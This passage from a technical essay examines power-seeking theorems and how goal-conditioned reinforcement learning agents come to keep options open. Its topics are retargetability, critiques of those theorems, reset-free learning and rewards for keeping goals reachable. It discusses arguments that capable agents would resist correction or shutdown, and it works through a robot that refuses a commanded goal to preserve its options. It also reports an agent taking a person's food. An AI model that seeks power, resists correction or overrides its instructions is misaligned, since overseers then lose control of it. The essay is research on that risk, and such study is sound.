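The example depends on an overlap, because the robot can reach the yard and the shed by either route. Suppose instead that two actions lead to separate sets of places to settle, and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues show that the action leading to the larger set tends to be optimal for a perfectly patient agent, and also tends to be more POWER-seeking. They expect such choices to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

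### Retargetability

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They treat a decision-maker as a function that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. The decision-maker is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some way of shuffling the setting turns every preference for A over B into a preference for B over A.

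Suppose Pac-Man's game can end with the ghost, a cherry or an apple, which are worth 10, 5 and 0 to him. He chooses the ghost. If we swap the values of the ghost and the cherry, he chooses the cherry, and if we swap those of the ghost and the apple, he chooses the apple. Each setting of the values that sends him to the ghost therefore gives two others in which he stays alive. In general, if each of n shuffles turns every setting that favours option A into one that favours option B, and no two shuffles ever produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

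Turner and Tadepalli apply this to the first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game with five possible actions. They consider a simple learner that tries actions partly at random, estimates the reward of each, and picks the one with the highest estimate. This learner is retargetable in four ways from "down" to the other actions, so at least four times as many reward settings make it more likely to choose one of the others as make it more likely to choose "down".

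The definition also covers a decision-maker that ignores its setting and picks one of Pac-Man's three endings at random. It avoids the ghost two thirds of the time because only one of the three endings is the ghost. It tends to seek power by Turner and Tadepalli's criterion, although it has no goals. By contrast, a decision-maker that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable.

For a goal-conditioned policy, the setting we change is the goal. If the policy usually reaches whatever goal it receives, we can retarget it from A to B by replacing a goal in A with a goal in B. Training makes the policy retargetable because it rewards the policy for changing its behaviour when the goal changes. In the fork, we can replace the terminal state as the goal with any of the three states on the right, so at least three times as many goals should lead right as into the terminal state, and the actual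 count was three to one.

The policy needn't be perfect for this to work. Suppose it takes the correct first action 70% of the time and each of the two wrong ones 15% of the time. It is still more likely to go right than to enter the terminal state for three of the goals, and less likely for only one. At the start of training, a policy might ignore its goal input and always go left, so changing the goal would not retarget it. Getting better at reaching goals generally makes the policy more retargetable, because its behaviour depends more on the goal.

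Turner and Tadepalli distinguish between retargetability, a property of the training process, and power-seeking, a property of the trained policy. In their main examples, the designer retargets an agent by choosing another reward function and training again. A goal sampler retargets the agent at the start of every episode, without retraining. The tendency that Turner and Tadepalli describe across many possible agents can therefore appear within the history of a single autotelic agent.

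However, a shuffle counts only if it produces a setting the decision-maker can receive. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. This makes sense if rewards can depend on the vase. But if the robot's goals specify only its own position, like those of the four-legged robots in Florensa and colleagues' mazes, none of its goals gives it a reason to keep the vase intact, and it will knock the vase over whenever that shortens its route.

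### Are permutations a guide to real agents?

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) concludes from this work that most agents' goals conflict with ours and that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". He and his colleagues were more cautious in the original paper, where they wrote that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

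Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that even the cautious version needs more support. He reads the claim about "most" reward functions in two ways. It might describe how a particular agent decides, but that agent maximises its own reward, and what it would do with shuffled rewards doesn't affect its choice. Or it might mean that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the shuffled reward functions. This second reading requires showing that designers trying to produce a good reward function could easily produce a shuffled one instead.

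Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean the first man is only by luck not a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most permutations of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

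Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note in their original paper that some reward functions in an orbit may be more likely to occur than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems don't show how hard this is, because they don't model how designers choose rewards or how agents learn values.

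Much of this dispute disappears when we know an agent's goal distribution. The alternative goals are real because the sampler draws them, and we know how often it draws each one. We can say that the agent in the fork will go right for three of its eight goals without assuming anything about what its designers might have done. But we have no reason to count the goals equally if the sampler doesn't draw them equally often. Thorstad's objection applies again when a language model invents the goals or the sampler changes unpredictably, because we then have to assume a distribution and defend it.

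### A shutdown state with a hundred rooms

Thorstad also questions whether it makes sense to count states. He imagines replacing the terminal state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state corresponds to something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of what the agent can do on either side of the fork. By the logic of the theorems, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland.

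If this prediction is right, designers can easily make agents harmless. It may be wrong because a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In that case, the number of states would not reliably predict what the agent does. The argument that agents avoid shutdown would have the same problem, because it relies on counting shutdown as one state among many.

One can reply that the theorems apply only when rewards vary freely across the states in the model, and that whoever builds the model decides whether two situations count as different states. This answers the logical point, but it means that a prediction about a real agent depends on finding the right way to divide its world into states.

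A goal-conditioned agent's sampler already divides the states into goals, and how often the agent enters Dreamland depends on that division. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states, so the fork now has 107. If the sampler draws every state equally often as a goal, the agent enters Dreamland in at least 93% of episodes. If the sampler treats "be in Dreamland" as one of eight equally likely goals, the agent enters it for only one goal in eight.

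### From keeping options to taking power from others

Much of Thorstad's criticism concerns the gap between the theorems and the catastrophe that people infer from them. Power could be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it, and agents could pursue it without going so far as to permanently disempower humanity. For example, Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

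Gaining power in Turner and colleagues' sense also doesn't always mean taking it from someone. Thorstad points out that an agent might improve its ability to reach its goals in order to save the whales. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers other agents. They only conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

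*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, suggests what such an argument would need. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with whatever any one of them proposed. Each friend has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it.

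Knowing the goal distribution doesn't answer this objection. We can use it to predict that an agent will go right, but to find out whether this leaves anyone else worse off, we would have to include the other agents in the model and measure what happens to their options.

In the bank robbery comparison, Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank because he has several values at the same time. A goal-conditioned agent may have thousands of goals, but it pursues them one at a time. A goal of treating people fairly would therefore not restrain it while it pursued another goal, unless the reward for that goal also included fairness.

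Thorstad also raises what he calls the wise fool problem. Arguments about catastrophe assume an agent clever enough to overpower humanity, but the theorems use simple reinforcement learning models of that agent. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that highly capable agents will pursue internal goals, and that different reward settings would lead to different goals. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they have proved. His objection matters less for the simulated arms and mazes in most autotelic research, because the agents there are reinforcement learners and nobody expects them to overpower people.

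### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that agents tend to pursue power. He considers a "random agent", whose goals are drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome, rules out no set of preferences, and gives complete indifference zero probability. The agent maximises expected utility and picks at random when options are equally good.

A random agent is more likely than not to choose one position over another if the first offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the second offers, and more. If the larger set of distributions extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first position. But if the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, Tarsney proves only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the first position as the second. His proof includes a case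 where the two choices are equally likely, much as left and right are in the fork with single-state goals.

Many pairs of positions fall outside all these cases. Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can cover every pair and still predict what random agents tend to choose. In his example, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With eight outcomes, the expected utilities are as follows:

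| Agent's preferences | Rule out one outcome | Triple the odds of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One bad outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| One good outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants the power to avoid it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants the power to bring it about. Unless we know which kind of agent we have, we can't say which option gives it more power in a sense that would predict its choice.

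This limitation does not apply when the goal distribution is known, because we can then calculate an average value for each option and rank them all. An autotelic agent whose goals are single states is hard to please in Tarsney's sense because only one outcome satisfies each goal, so it would choose to triple the odds. The ranking might change if the sampler switched to goals such as "stay out of the lava", which almost any outcome satisfies.

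Tarsney expects power to predict an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than that, whatever it wants, and many would accept large losses or risks to get it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or the losses would be very large. In a world of many competing agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous, Tarsney thinks the tendency to seek power may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

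More modest resources can also help with every goal. Suppose a robot has a 60% chance of reaching any of its goals with a low battery and a 90% chance with a full one. Going to the charger carries some risk, p, of an accident that ends the attempt. Charging is worthwhile if 0.9 × (1 − p) is greater than 0.6, which is true for any risk below one in three. At such a risk, the robot would go to the charger whichever goal the sampler had drawn.

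This tendency is much stronger than the one in the fork, where different goals lead in different directions. Training has reinforced charging only as a way to reach the current goal, though an observer who saw the robot charge before every task might conclude that it valued a full battery for its own sake or was preparing for whatever came next. If the robot were one step from its goal and certain to reach it, it would have no reason to charge first, even if its battery would then be flat when the next goal arrived.

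## When does a sequence of goals give a reason to keep options open?

A sequence of goals gives an agent a reason to keep its options open only if three conditions hold. The environment must carry over from one goal to the next, rewards from later goals must count towards earlier actions, and the sampler must keep drawing goals that the agent could lose the ability to reach. The standard autotelic loop fails the first condition because it resets the environment before every new goal.

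### A hub, three rooms and a pit

Suppose a robot starts at a hub with doors to three rooms and a pit. It can leave any room but not the pit. The sampler draws one of the three rooms or the pit as the goal, each with probability 1/4. The robot then has a fixed period, or window, to get there, which is always long enough if the goal is still reachable. The robot scores 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. When the window closes, the sampler draws the next goal and the robot continues from wherever it is.

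If training counts only the score in the current window, the robot learns to enter the pit whenever the pit is the goal, because entering scores 1 and staying out scores 0. After that, the robot succeeds only when the sampler draws the pit again, so it scores 1/4 on average in each remaining window.

Now suppose that training maximises the total score over the whole sequence. Let W_n be the best expected total when the robot is outside the pit with n windows left and doesn't yet know the next goal. With probability 3/4 the goal is a room, so the robot scores 1 and stays free. With probability 1/4 the goal is the pit, and the robot takes the better of entering and refusing:

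W_n = 3/4 · (1 + W_{n−1}) + 1/4 · max( 1 + (n − 1)/4, W_{n−1} )

Starting from W_0 = 0, this gives best totals of 1, 1.8125 and 2.5625 for one, two and three windows. The two quantities inside the maximum show what the robot should do when the goal is the pit:

| Windows still to follow | Total if it enters | Total if it refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Enter |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 | Enter |
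| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8125 | Refuse |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.5625 | Refuse |

The robot should always enter if only one window follows, because success in that window can't be worth more than the success it would give up by refusing now, but it should refuse if two or more follow. Over a long sequence, a robot that refuses succeeds in 75% of windows, while one that enters on request ends up in the pit and succeeds in 25%.

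The refusing robot would score lower on an ordinary test, in which an experimenter returns both robots to the hub before each goal. It would reach three of the four goals, while the robot that enters the pit would reach all four.

Whether the robot should refuse to enter the pit also depends on how often the sampler draws the pit as a goal. If that happens nine times in ten, the robot should enter no matter how many windows remain, because being in the pit then satisfies most later goals.

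### How later goals affect the score of an action

Suppose the robot pursues goal g and ends the window in state s′. The score for its actions is then

success on g + β · E[ V(s′, g′) ], with g′ drawn from the goal distribution

where V(s′, g′) is the best total from s′ onwards when the next goal is g′, and β is the weight of a reward one window later. Ordinary goal-conditioned training sets β to zero. A reset replaces s′ with a starting state that doesn't depend on what the robot did, so the second term is the same for every action and can't affect the choice.

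If there is no reset and β is above zero, the second term rewards the robot for ending up in states that are valuable on average across goals. When only one window remains, E[ V(s′, g′) ] is exactly the average optimal value of s′. In longer sequences, it is the average of the best totals achievable over all remaining windows.

The score for a single action now includes the average over goals. So unlike ordinary goal-conditioned training, this training reinforces actions partly because they lead to states that are valuable for many goals.

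For ten windows, the four combinations give the following expected totals:

| | Later rewards don't count | Later rewards count |
|---|---|---|
| Reset after every goal | Enters the pit; 10 | Enters the pit; 10 |
| No reset | Enters the pit; 5.33 | Refuses until the last two windows; 7.81 |

In an endless sequence, the choice depends on β. Entering the pit gains 1 now and loses 1/2 in every later window. These losses add up to β/(2(1 − β)), which is more than 1 only if β is above 2/3.

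That threshold can be hard to meet when the agent discounts rewards at every step. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which simulated robots go from one task to the next in the same scene. Its written training objective adds up discounted rewards across task switches. Each task lasts 80 steps and γ is 0.99, so a reward one task later has 0.99^80, or about 45%, of the weight of a reward now. A robot with these settings would still enter the pit in the example. To stay out, it would need a γ of about 0.995 or more. If an implementation cuts off the sum of rewards at each task switch, β is zero even if the written objective includes later tasks.

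Resets and cut-offs don't have to coincide. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, concludes from earlier research that the boundaries used in learning values should be independent of artificial resets. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), for example, returns the agent to its starting state at random moments but calculates values as if these resets had not happened. The resets change which experiences the agent learns from, but not which policy is best. If we trained the robot on its sequence of goals in this way, it would learn to avoid the pit, even though a reset would soon have rescued it during training.

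### When the sampler drops the lost goals

Suppose instead that the sampler draws only goals the robot can still reach. Nothing changes at the hub, because all four places are reachable, but in the pit the robot now scores 1 in every window, like the agent in the fork's terminal state. With two windows to follow, entering is worth 3 and refusing is worth 2. The robot no longer has a reason to refuse, even though nothing resets and every later reward counts.

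If the robot reached the rooms only 90% of the time, it would expect a higher score inside the pit than outside, so it would have a reason to get rid of its options. A sampler that drops goals only after repeated failures would create the same incentive after a delay.

### A goal the agent doesn't know yet

So far, the robot has always known its current goal. An agent that is unsure of its goal may have a reason to keep its options open, but only if it will eventually find out what the goal is.

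When several reward functions share a goal code z, the best policy for z is the one that is optimal for r_z, the probability-weighted average of those reward functions. Ollivier proves this in Proposition 2.

1. Under a fixed policy, the value of a reward function is the sum, over all states, of the discounted time the policy spends in the state multiplied by the reward there.
2. The agent sees only z, so it spends its time in the same way whichever of the reward functions is the true one. Averaging the values therefore gives the same result as averaging the rewards first.
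3. Finding the best policy for z is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with r_z as its reward.

As a result, uncertainty doesn't make the agent cautious. Ollivier notes that the policy goes straight to the state where r_z is highest, if it can, and stays there. Suppose the robot's code means "the pit" with probability 0.4 and each of the rooms with probability 0.2. The average reward is highest in the pit, so the best policy is to enter it, which succeeds 40% of the time. Waiting at the hub wouldn't help, because the robot will never get more information about its goal.

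If the robot will learn its goal before it has to commit itself, it should wait at the hub and then succeed every time. The benefit of knowing the goal before choosing a policy is the average of the maxima minus the maximum of the average:

E[ max_π V^π(s, g) ] − max_π E[ V^π(s, g) ]

This difference can't be negative, because no single policy does better on any goal than the best policy for that goal. Decision theorists call it the expected value of perfect information. At the hub it is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. In the pit it is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, because the robot has no choices left.

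The first term is the average optimal value from which Turner and colleagues derive POWER. The second is the value an agent can get if it never learns its goal. A state's POWER therefore includes the value of options that are useful only to an agent that will learn its goal.

When waiting makes success less valuable, the robot has to weigh that loss against the chance of learning its goal. Suppose the value of any success falls from 1 to 0.8 if the robot waits, and the robot learns its goal with probability p. If it learns nothing, it can still enter the pit afterwards. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.8 × (p + 0.4 × (1 − p)), compared with 0.4 for entering at once, so the robot should wait if p is greater than 1/6.

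The original sequence of goals has the same structure. The robot knows the current goal but learns each later goal only when its window opens. If it had to choose where to go in later windows without ever learning their goals, being at the hub would be worth 1/4 per window, the same as being in the pit. With two windows to follow, entering the pit would then be worth 1.5 and refusing would be worth 0.5.

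Knowing all the goals in advance would also change the decision. If the list is "pit, room, room", the robot should refuse the pit and collect 2. If it is "pit, pit, room", it should enter and collect 2. In both cases, it needs to keep open only the options on its list. An agent has a reason to keep many options open only if its later goals are uncertain now but will be known in time to act on them.

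Ollivier also considers penalising policies whose results vary a lot from one reward function to another. Under white-noise rewards, this penalty pushes the agent to spread its time over more states. That protects it against a very bad result, much as an investor spreads money over several companies. But this differs from keeping options open, because the agent never chooses between the states in response to new information. For tasks that are not fully specified in advance, Ollivier suggests meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to adapt as they learn more about the task.

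### Learning without resets

Robotics researchers want to avoid resets mainly because a person has to do them. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) note that a typical training environment resets every 100 to 1,000 steps, which may be only seconds or minutes. They suggest that a person might reasonably intervene every few hours or days, roughly every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

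Two ways to judge an agent that learns without regular resets are the deployment setting and the continuing setting. In the deployment setting, the agent practises continuously, but the experimenter tests its policy from the starting state. In the continuing setting, the score is the agent's average reward over its lifetime. For example, a cleaning robot might have to show after training that it can clean a messy home, or it might have to keep the same home clean while it learns.

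In the hub example, a deployment test with one goal at a time favours the robot that enters the pit on request, because it succeeds at all four goals, while the continuing setting favours the robot that refuses. Removing resets from training therefore doesn't by itself make keeping options open part of the objective.

Some research assumes that the conflict doesn't arise. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) allows for states from which an agent can't return, but assumes that the best policy never leaves the region connected to the starting states. This assumption fails for the robot that follows every request if the pit is a possible goal.

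#### A veto on irreversible actions

An agent can have a reason to avoid a pit without being able to learn to avoid it. If the agent is never reset, it can fall in only once, and after that it can't collect experience outside the pit. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset.

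Their method aims to make such resets rare. It trains a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return to the starting state. Before the forward policy takes an action, the method estimates how much reward the reset policy would get afterwards. If the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this is an estimate of the probability of getting back. If the estimate is below a threshold, the method blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. A person steps in only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

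One experiment, in a small grid world, resembles the hub and pit. The agent could complete its task at either of two goals, one of which it could never leave. The forward policy did not favor either goal, but the reset policy repeatedly stopped the agent from entering the inescapable one. In a similar grid world, Eysenbach and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.4, and the agent needed 78% fewer manual resets without taking more steps to solve the task. On a simulated pushing task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets.

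The forward policy in this method receives reward only for the task, so training doesn't teach it to keep options open, and the veto preserves them instead. In the hub example, a strict veto would keep the robot out of the pit even in the last two windows, when entering would be worthwhile. The loss is small, since the robot's expected total is never more than 0.3125 below the best possible, however long the sequence.

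A veto on irreversible actions can also conflict with seeking POWER. Suppose a one-way door leads from the hub to another building, which contains copies of the three rooms and ten more. If all these rooms are possible goals, going through the door gives the robot many more options than staying. A method that requires the robot to be able to return to the start would forbid it. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) make the different criticism that a reward for reversibility treats breaking an egg the same as setting the kitchen on fire.

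Later methods address some practical weaknesses. Lee (2025), in *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments*, detects irreversible states from the behaviour in them, without task-specific knowledge, and reports better results than earlier methods with fewer manual resets. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates the probability that the agent can return to an earlier state, and rolls back risky steps. In a standard grid world with a cliff, it reduced falls by over 99.8%.

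#### Agents that get stuck anyway

More recent tests suggest that these methods don't remove the problem. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) varies how large or severe the irreversible part of an environment is. To check whether an agent is stuck, it saves the simulation's state, searches for a way back to the starting conditions, and then restores the saved state.

In one task, a simulated robot arm moves an object on a table. As the targets got closer to the edge, the share of test runs in which the object fell out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents trained without resets and stayed at zero for agents trained with them. Shaik and Venkataraman then added a shelf within the arm's reach to catch the object. The object left the table just as often, but the arm could always retrieve it.

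In a navigation task with a trap on the way to the goal, the *Leave no Trace* method also got permanently trapped in nearly all runs at the most severe setting. *Learning to Undo* was among the other methods that got trapped increasingly often. The reset-free methods didn't get stuck when the trap was escapable and the task was otherwise identical, which is good evidence that irreversibility caused the failures rather than the shape of the obstacle.

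Even a small risk of getting stuck gives an agent a reason to keep its options open when the sequence of goals is long. If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of getting stuck at each step, it has a 37% chance of still being free after 1,000 steps and less than a 1% chance after 5,000.

The traps in this benchmark were accidents on the way to a goal, whereas the pit is sometimes the goal itself. The experiments therefore show whether agents can avoid getting stuck, not whether they would give up a success to avoid it. When Shaik and Venkataraman used the simulator's own knowledge to steer the agent away from the trap, it avoided the trap at every setting, but its rate of reaching the goal fell from 100% to 54% at the middle setting and to zero at the two most severe ones.

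An average over many runs can also be a poor guide to what happens in one long run, as Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. Suppose a door leads to the hub half the time and to the pit otherwise. If the robot refuses the pit whenever it can, its long-run success is 75% if it reaches the hub and 25% if it lands in the pit, for an average of 50%. An agent that maximises expected success would choose this door over a place where long-run success is certain to be 45%, although half of such agents would then be stuck in the pit forever.

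#### Does practice on sequences teach tidiness?

Wu and colleagues studied sequences of goals more directly. They used large pretrained networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Each scene had four tasks, each of which was to put one of two objects on one of two receptacles. A model called OpenVLA reached a success rate of 65% when the scene was reset after every task, 37% when it was reset after every four tasks, and 0% when it was reset after every 32. Success was highest just after a reset and then declined, because objects drifted apart and eventually out of the robot's reach.

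The most effective remedy was to reset the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or out of reach, which raised another model's success from 14% to 64%. But resets also change the robot's incentives. If losing an object brings a fresh scene, it does no harm in later tasks, and may even help if the scene was already a mess. In the hub example, a rescue from the pit with no penalty would make entering worthwhile at any point in the sequence. With a penalty of more than 1 point, the robot would again refuse to enter. *Leave no Trace* mentions penalizing manual resets but doesn't test it.

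Wu and colleagues also found that less frequent resets helped. They gave the models four tasks in a row, starting with objects close together or touching. Models trained with a reset after every four tasks did about as well on the first task as models trained with a reset after every task, but did better on the later ones. On the second task, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time instead of 26%.

These models may have learned to leave the scene in a better state for the next task. They may also have become better at working in a mess through practice. The second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the gain, because the same training also improved success on single tasks in crowded scenes. To separate the two explanations, one could have each model do the first task and a third model do the second task in both cases. If the third model did better after one model than after the other,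 the difference would have to come from how they had left the scene.

### A sampler that plans for long-run progress

An autotelic agent could also avoid the pit by never choosing it as a goal. The samplers described earlier mostly use recent results and don't plan ahead. But a designer could train the sampler by reinforcement learning, with the agent's total learning progress as its reward. Whether this would create a reason to keep options open depends on how the designer measures progress.

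Suppose the robot starts with no skill at reaching any of the four places, and each practice session at a place closes half the remaining gap to 100% success. The first session adds 0.5 to the success rate there, the second adds 0.25, and so on. Practising the pit always ends with the robot in it, where it can make no further progress. Progress counts 90% as much as the same progress made one window earlier.

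The sampler gains 0.5 from a session in the pit and loses 0.05 by postponing that session by one window. It should therefore keep choosing rooms as long as a session there adds more than 0.05. The fourth session in a room adds 0.0625 and the fifth about 0.031, so the best plan is four sessions in each of the three rooms and then the pit. By the thirteenth window, when the sampler sends the robot into the pit, the robot's success rate at reaching each room is about 94%. Once in the pit, it can never visit those rooms again.

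Under this sampler, an option has value only while the robot still has something to learn from it. This is a reason to postpone irreversible goals, but once the robot has nearly mastered everything else, a new and irreversible goal has the highest value.

A different measure would make the sampler avoid the pit altogether. Let C_k be the robot's average success on all four goals after window k, tested from wherever it then is. If progress is the change in C_k, the changes over n windows add up to

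(C_1 − C_0) + (C_2 − C_1) + … + (C_n − C_{n−1}) = C_n − C_0

Without discounting, the sampler therefore maximises the robot's success rate at the end of the sequence. That rate can't exceed 25% in the pit, so once the robot can reliably reach two of the rooms, the sampler has a reason never to choose the pit, even in the final window.

The sampler in CURIOUS chooses goals by the absolute size of each change in success, so losses count as much as gains. This works well when the sampler uses only recent progress and the environment resets. A sampler that planned ahead to maximise the same quantity without resets would have a reason to cause losses. If the robot's success at reaching each of the three rooms fell from 94% to zero, the losses would count as 2.8 points of progress, or 0.94 for each room.

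| What the sampler maximises over the long run | What it does about the pit |
|---|---|
| Success on whichever goals it chooses | Has no reason to avoid it, because the pit guarantees success |
| New skill, with later progress discounted | Postpones it until the rooms have little left to teach |
| Change in success on all four goals from the robot's current position | Avoids it once the robot can reach at least two rooms reliably |
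| Absolute size of those changes | May choose it in order to cause a large change |

Sharma and colleagues' continuing setting could cover a trained sampler, because it scores everything the learning algorithm does over the agent's lifetime. But the reward in that setting comes from outside the agent. If a designer fixed the four goals and their frequencies in advance and rewarded the sampler for lifetime success on them, the sampler would have the same reason to avoid the pit as the robot that maximises its total.

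In such a system, the sampler would preserve the agent's options, but the goal-conditioned policy might still enter the pit whenever the sampler chose it as a goal. The sampler could influence the policy only through its choice of goals. If the policy's usual route to a harmless room went through a one-way door, the sampler might learn to stop choosing that room, but it couldn't train the policy to take another route.

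## What happens when average goal-reaching value is itself rewarded?

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in small simulated worlds and rewarded them for average goal-reaching value. The agents took longer routes to keep other goals within reach, and in one experiment, an agent took away food that a person was about to eat. This work is probably the closest test of the step from estimating how valuable a state is for many goals to choosing actions because they lead to such states.

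An engineer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room can't list every object, such as a vase, that the robot should leave alone on the way. Krakovna and colleagues reason that breaking the vase matters because someone may later want the robot to put flowers in it, so they reward the agent for still being able to do other tasks.

### A reward for keeping goals reachable

At every step, the agent receives its ordinary task reward plus an auxiliary reward:

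r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V∗_i(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, V∗_i(s) is the best value the agent could get on that task from state s, and β sets how much future tasks matter. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely. The task pays 1 on arrival and then ends, so

V∗_i(s) = E[ γ^N ]

where N is the number of steps the best policy takes to get there. At γ = 0.99, a goal ten steps away is worth 0.90, a goal 100 steps away is worth 0.37, and an unreachable goal is worth nothing. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, because Krakovna and colleagues treat 1 − γ as the chance that the current task stops at any given step.

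The sum is the state's average optimal value when episodes end on arrival at the goal. It differs from POWER in two ways. It includes the goal of being in the present state, which adds the same amount to every state and so doesn't affect their ranking. It also doesn't depend on how long the agent can stay at a goal, which is true of other averages over such episodes.

A similar term appeared in the previous section, in the score of an action when a robot had to pursue one goal after another without resets. Here the designer adds the term to the reward, so the agent has a reason to keep its options open even if the environment resets after every task and the future tasks never arrive.

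Suppose a robot can occupy 20 positions in a room with a vase that is either intact or broken, which makes 40 states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 40, since it could break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only 20. If we ignore the discount on future tasks and the small auxiliary rewards along the way, breaking the vase lowers the average goal-reaching value from 1 to 0.5. Taking a six-step detour instead of the four-step direct route loses about 0.02 of the task reward to discounting at γ = 0.99, so the robot should go around the vase for any β above about 0.04.

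This works even if the robot doesn't prefer intact vases. Goals with a broken vase count just as much in the average, but the robot can break a vase and can't repair it.

### Reusing the goal-reaching network

In very small worlds, an agent can learn V∗ separately for every state and goal. For larger worlds, Krakovna and colleagues estimated V∗ with a universal value function like that of Schaul and colleagues, using only five numbers to represent each state and five to represent each goal.

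After every step, the agent updates these estimates for ten goals drawn from a store of 100 states it has encountered, so it learns about many goals while pursuing only its current task. The auxiliary reward then comes from an average over a sample of ten possible future tasks.

A goal-conditioned agent may already have such a network, because many methods use one to train the policy. To reward that agent for average value, a designer would only have to average the network's outputs over goals and add the result to the reward.

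### Vases, boxes and coins

Krakovna and colleagues compared four kinds of agent: one with no auxiliary reward, one with a reward for being able to return to the starting state, and two with the future-task reward. One of these last two also used a comparison with a default policy, which matters mainly in the sushi restaurant described below. Three of their grid worlds test whether the agent does unnecessary damage:

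- In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal.
- In Box, a box blocks the way. The quickest route pushes it into a corner for good, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the side. Neither lets the agent return to the exact starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box.
- In Soko-coin, the agent has to collect two or three coins, and it can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. The coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the task itself is irreversible.

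The table gives the average number of side effects per episode at the end of training, once the agents had stopped exploring. "Exact" agents learned a separate value for each pair of state and goal, and "network" agents used the universal value function.

| Auxiliary reward | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
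| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Without an auxiliary reward, the agent broke the vase in every episode. The reward for returning to the start worked only in Vase. In Box and Soko-coin, the agent would lose that reward whatever it did, so it took the fastest route. The exact future-task agents avoided all the damage in the worlds where they could run, because some future goals involved moving the boxes. With the network, the agents caused 65% to 73% fewer side effects in Soko-coin than agents with no auxiliary reward, but they still broke the vase in about one in eight episodes. Errors in the learned values are a likely reason, since the exact agents faced the same choice and never broke the vase.

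The future-task agents choose a longer route because it leads to a state that is valuable for many goals, and the agents without the bonus do not.

The experiments don't include an agent that learns the values of many goals without being rewarded for them, but we can work out what one would do in this setup. The universal value function affects behaviour only through the auxiliary reward, so with β at zero the agent would still walk into the vase, even if the network estimated perfectly how many goals breaking it would put out of reach. We can't infer from these results what happens when one network both estimates values and chooses actions.

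These experiments also can't show whether an agent would abandon its task to keep its options open. Krakovna and colleagues tried values of β from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest one at which the agent still earned full reward on its task, or at least 90% of it for the network agents. Suppose the robot at the hub with three rooms and a pit has the task of entering the pit. Ignoring delays, entering earns 1 + β/4 and staying out earns β, so the robot refuses if β is above 4/3. Their search would have rejected β = 3 because the robot stays out at that value, and settled on β = 1, where it enters.

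### Taking the sushi

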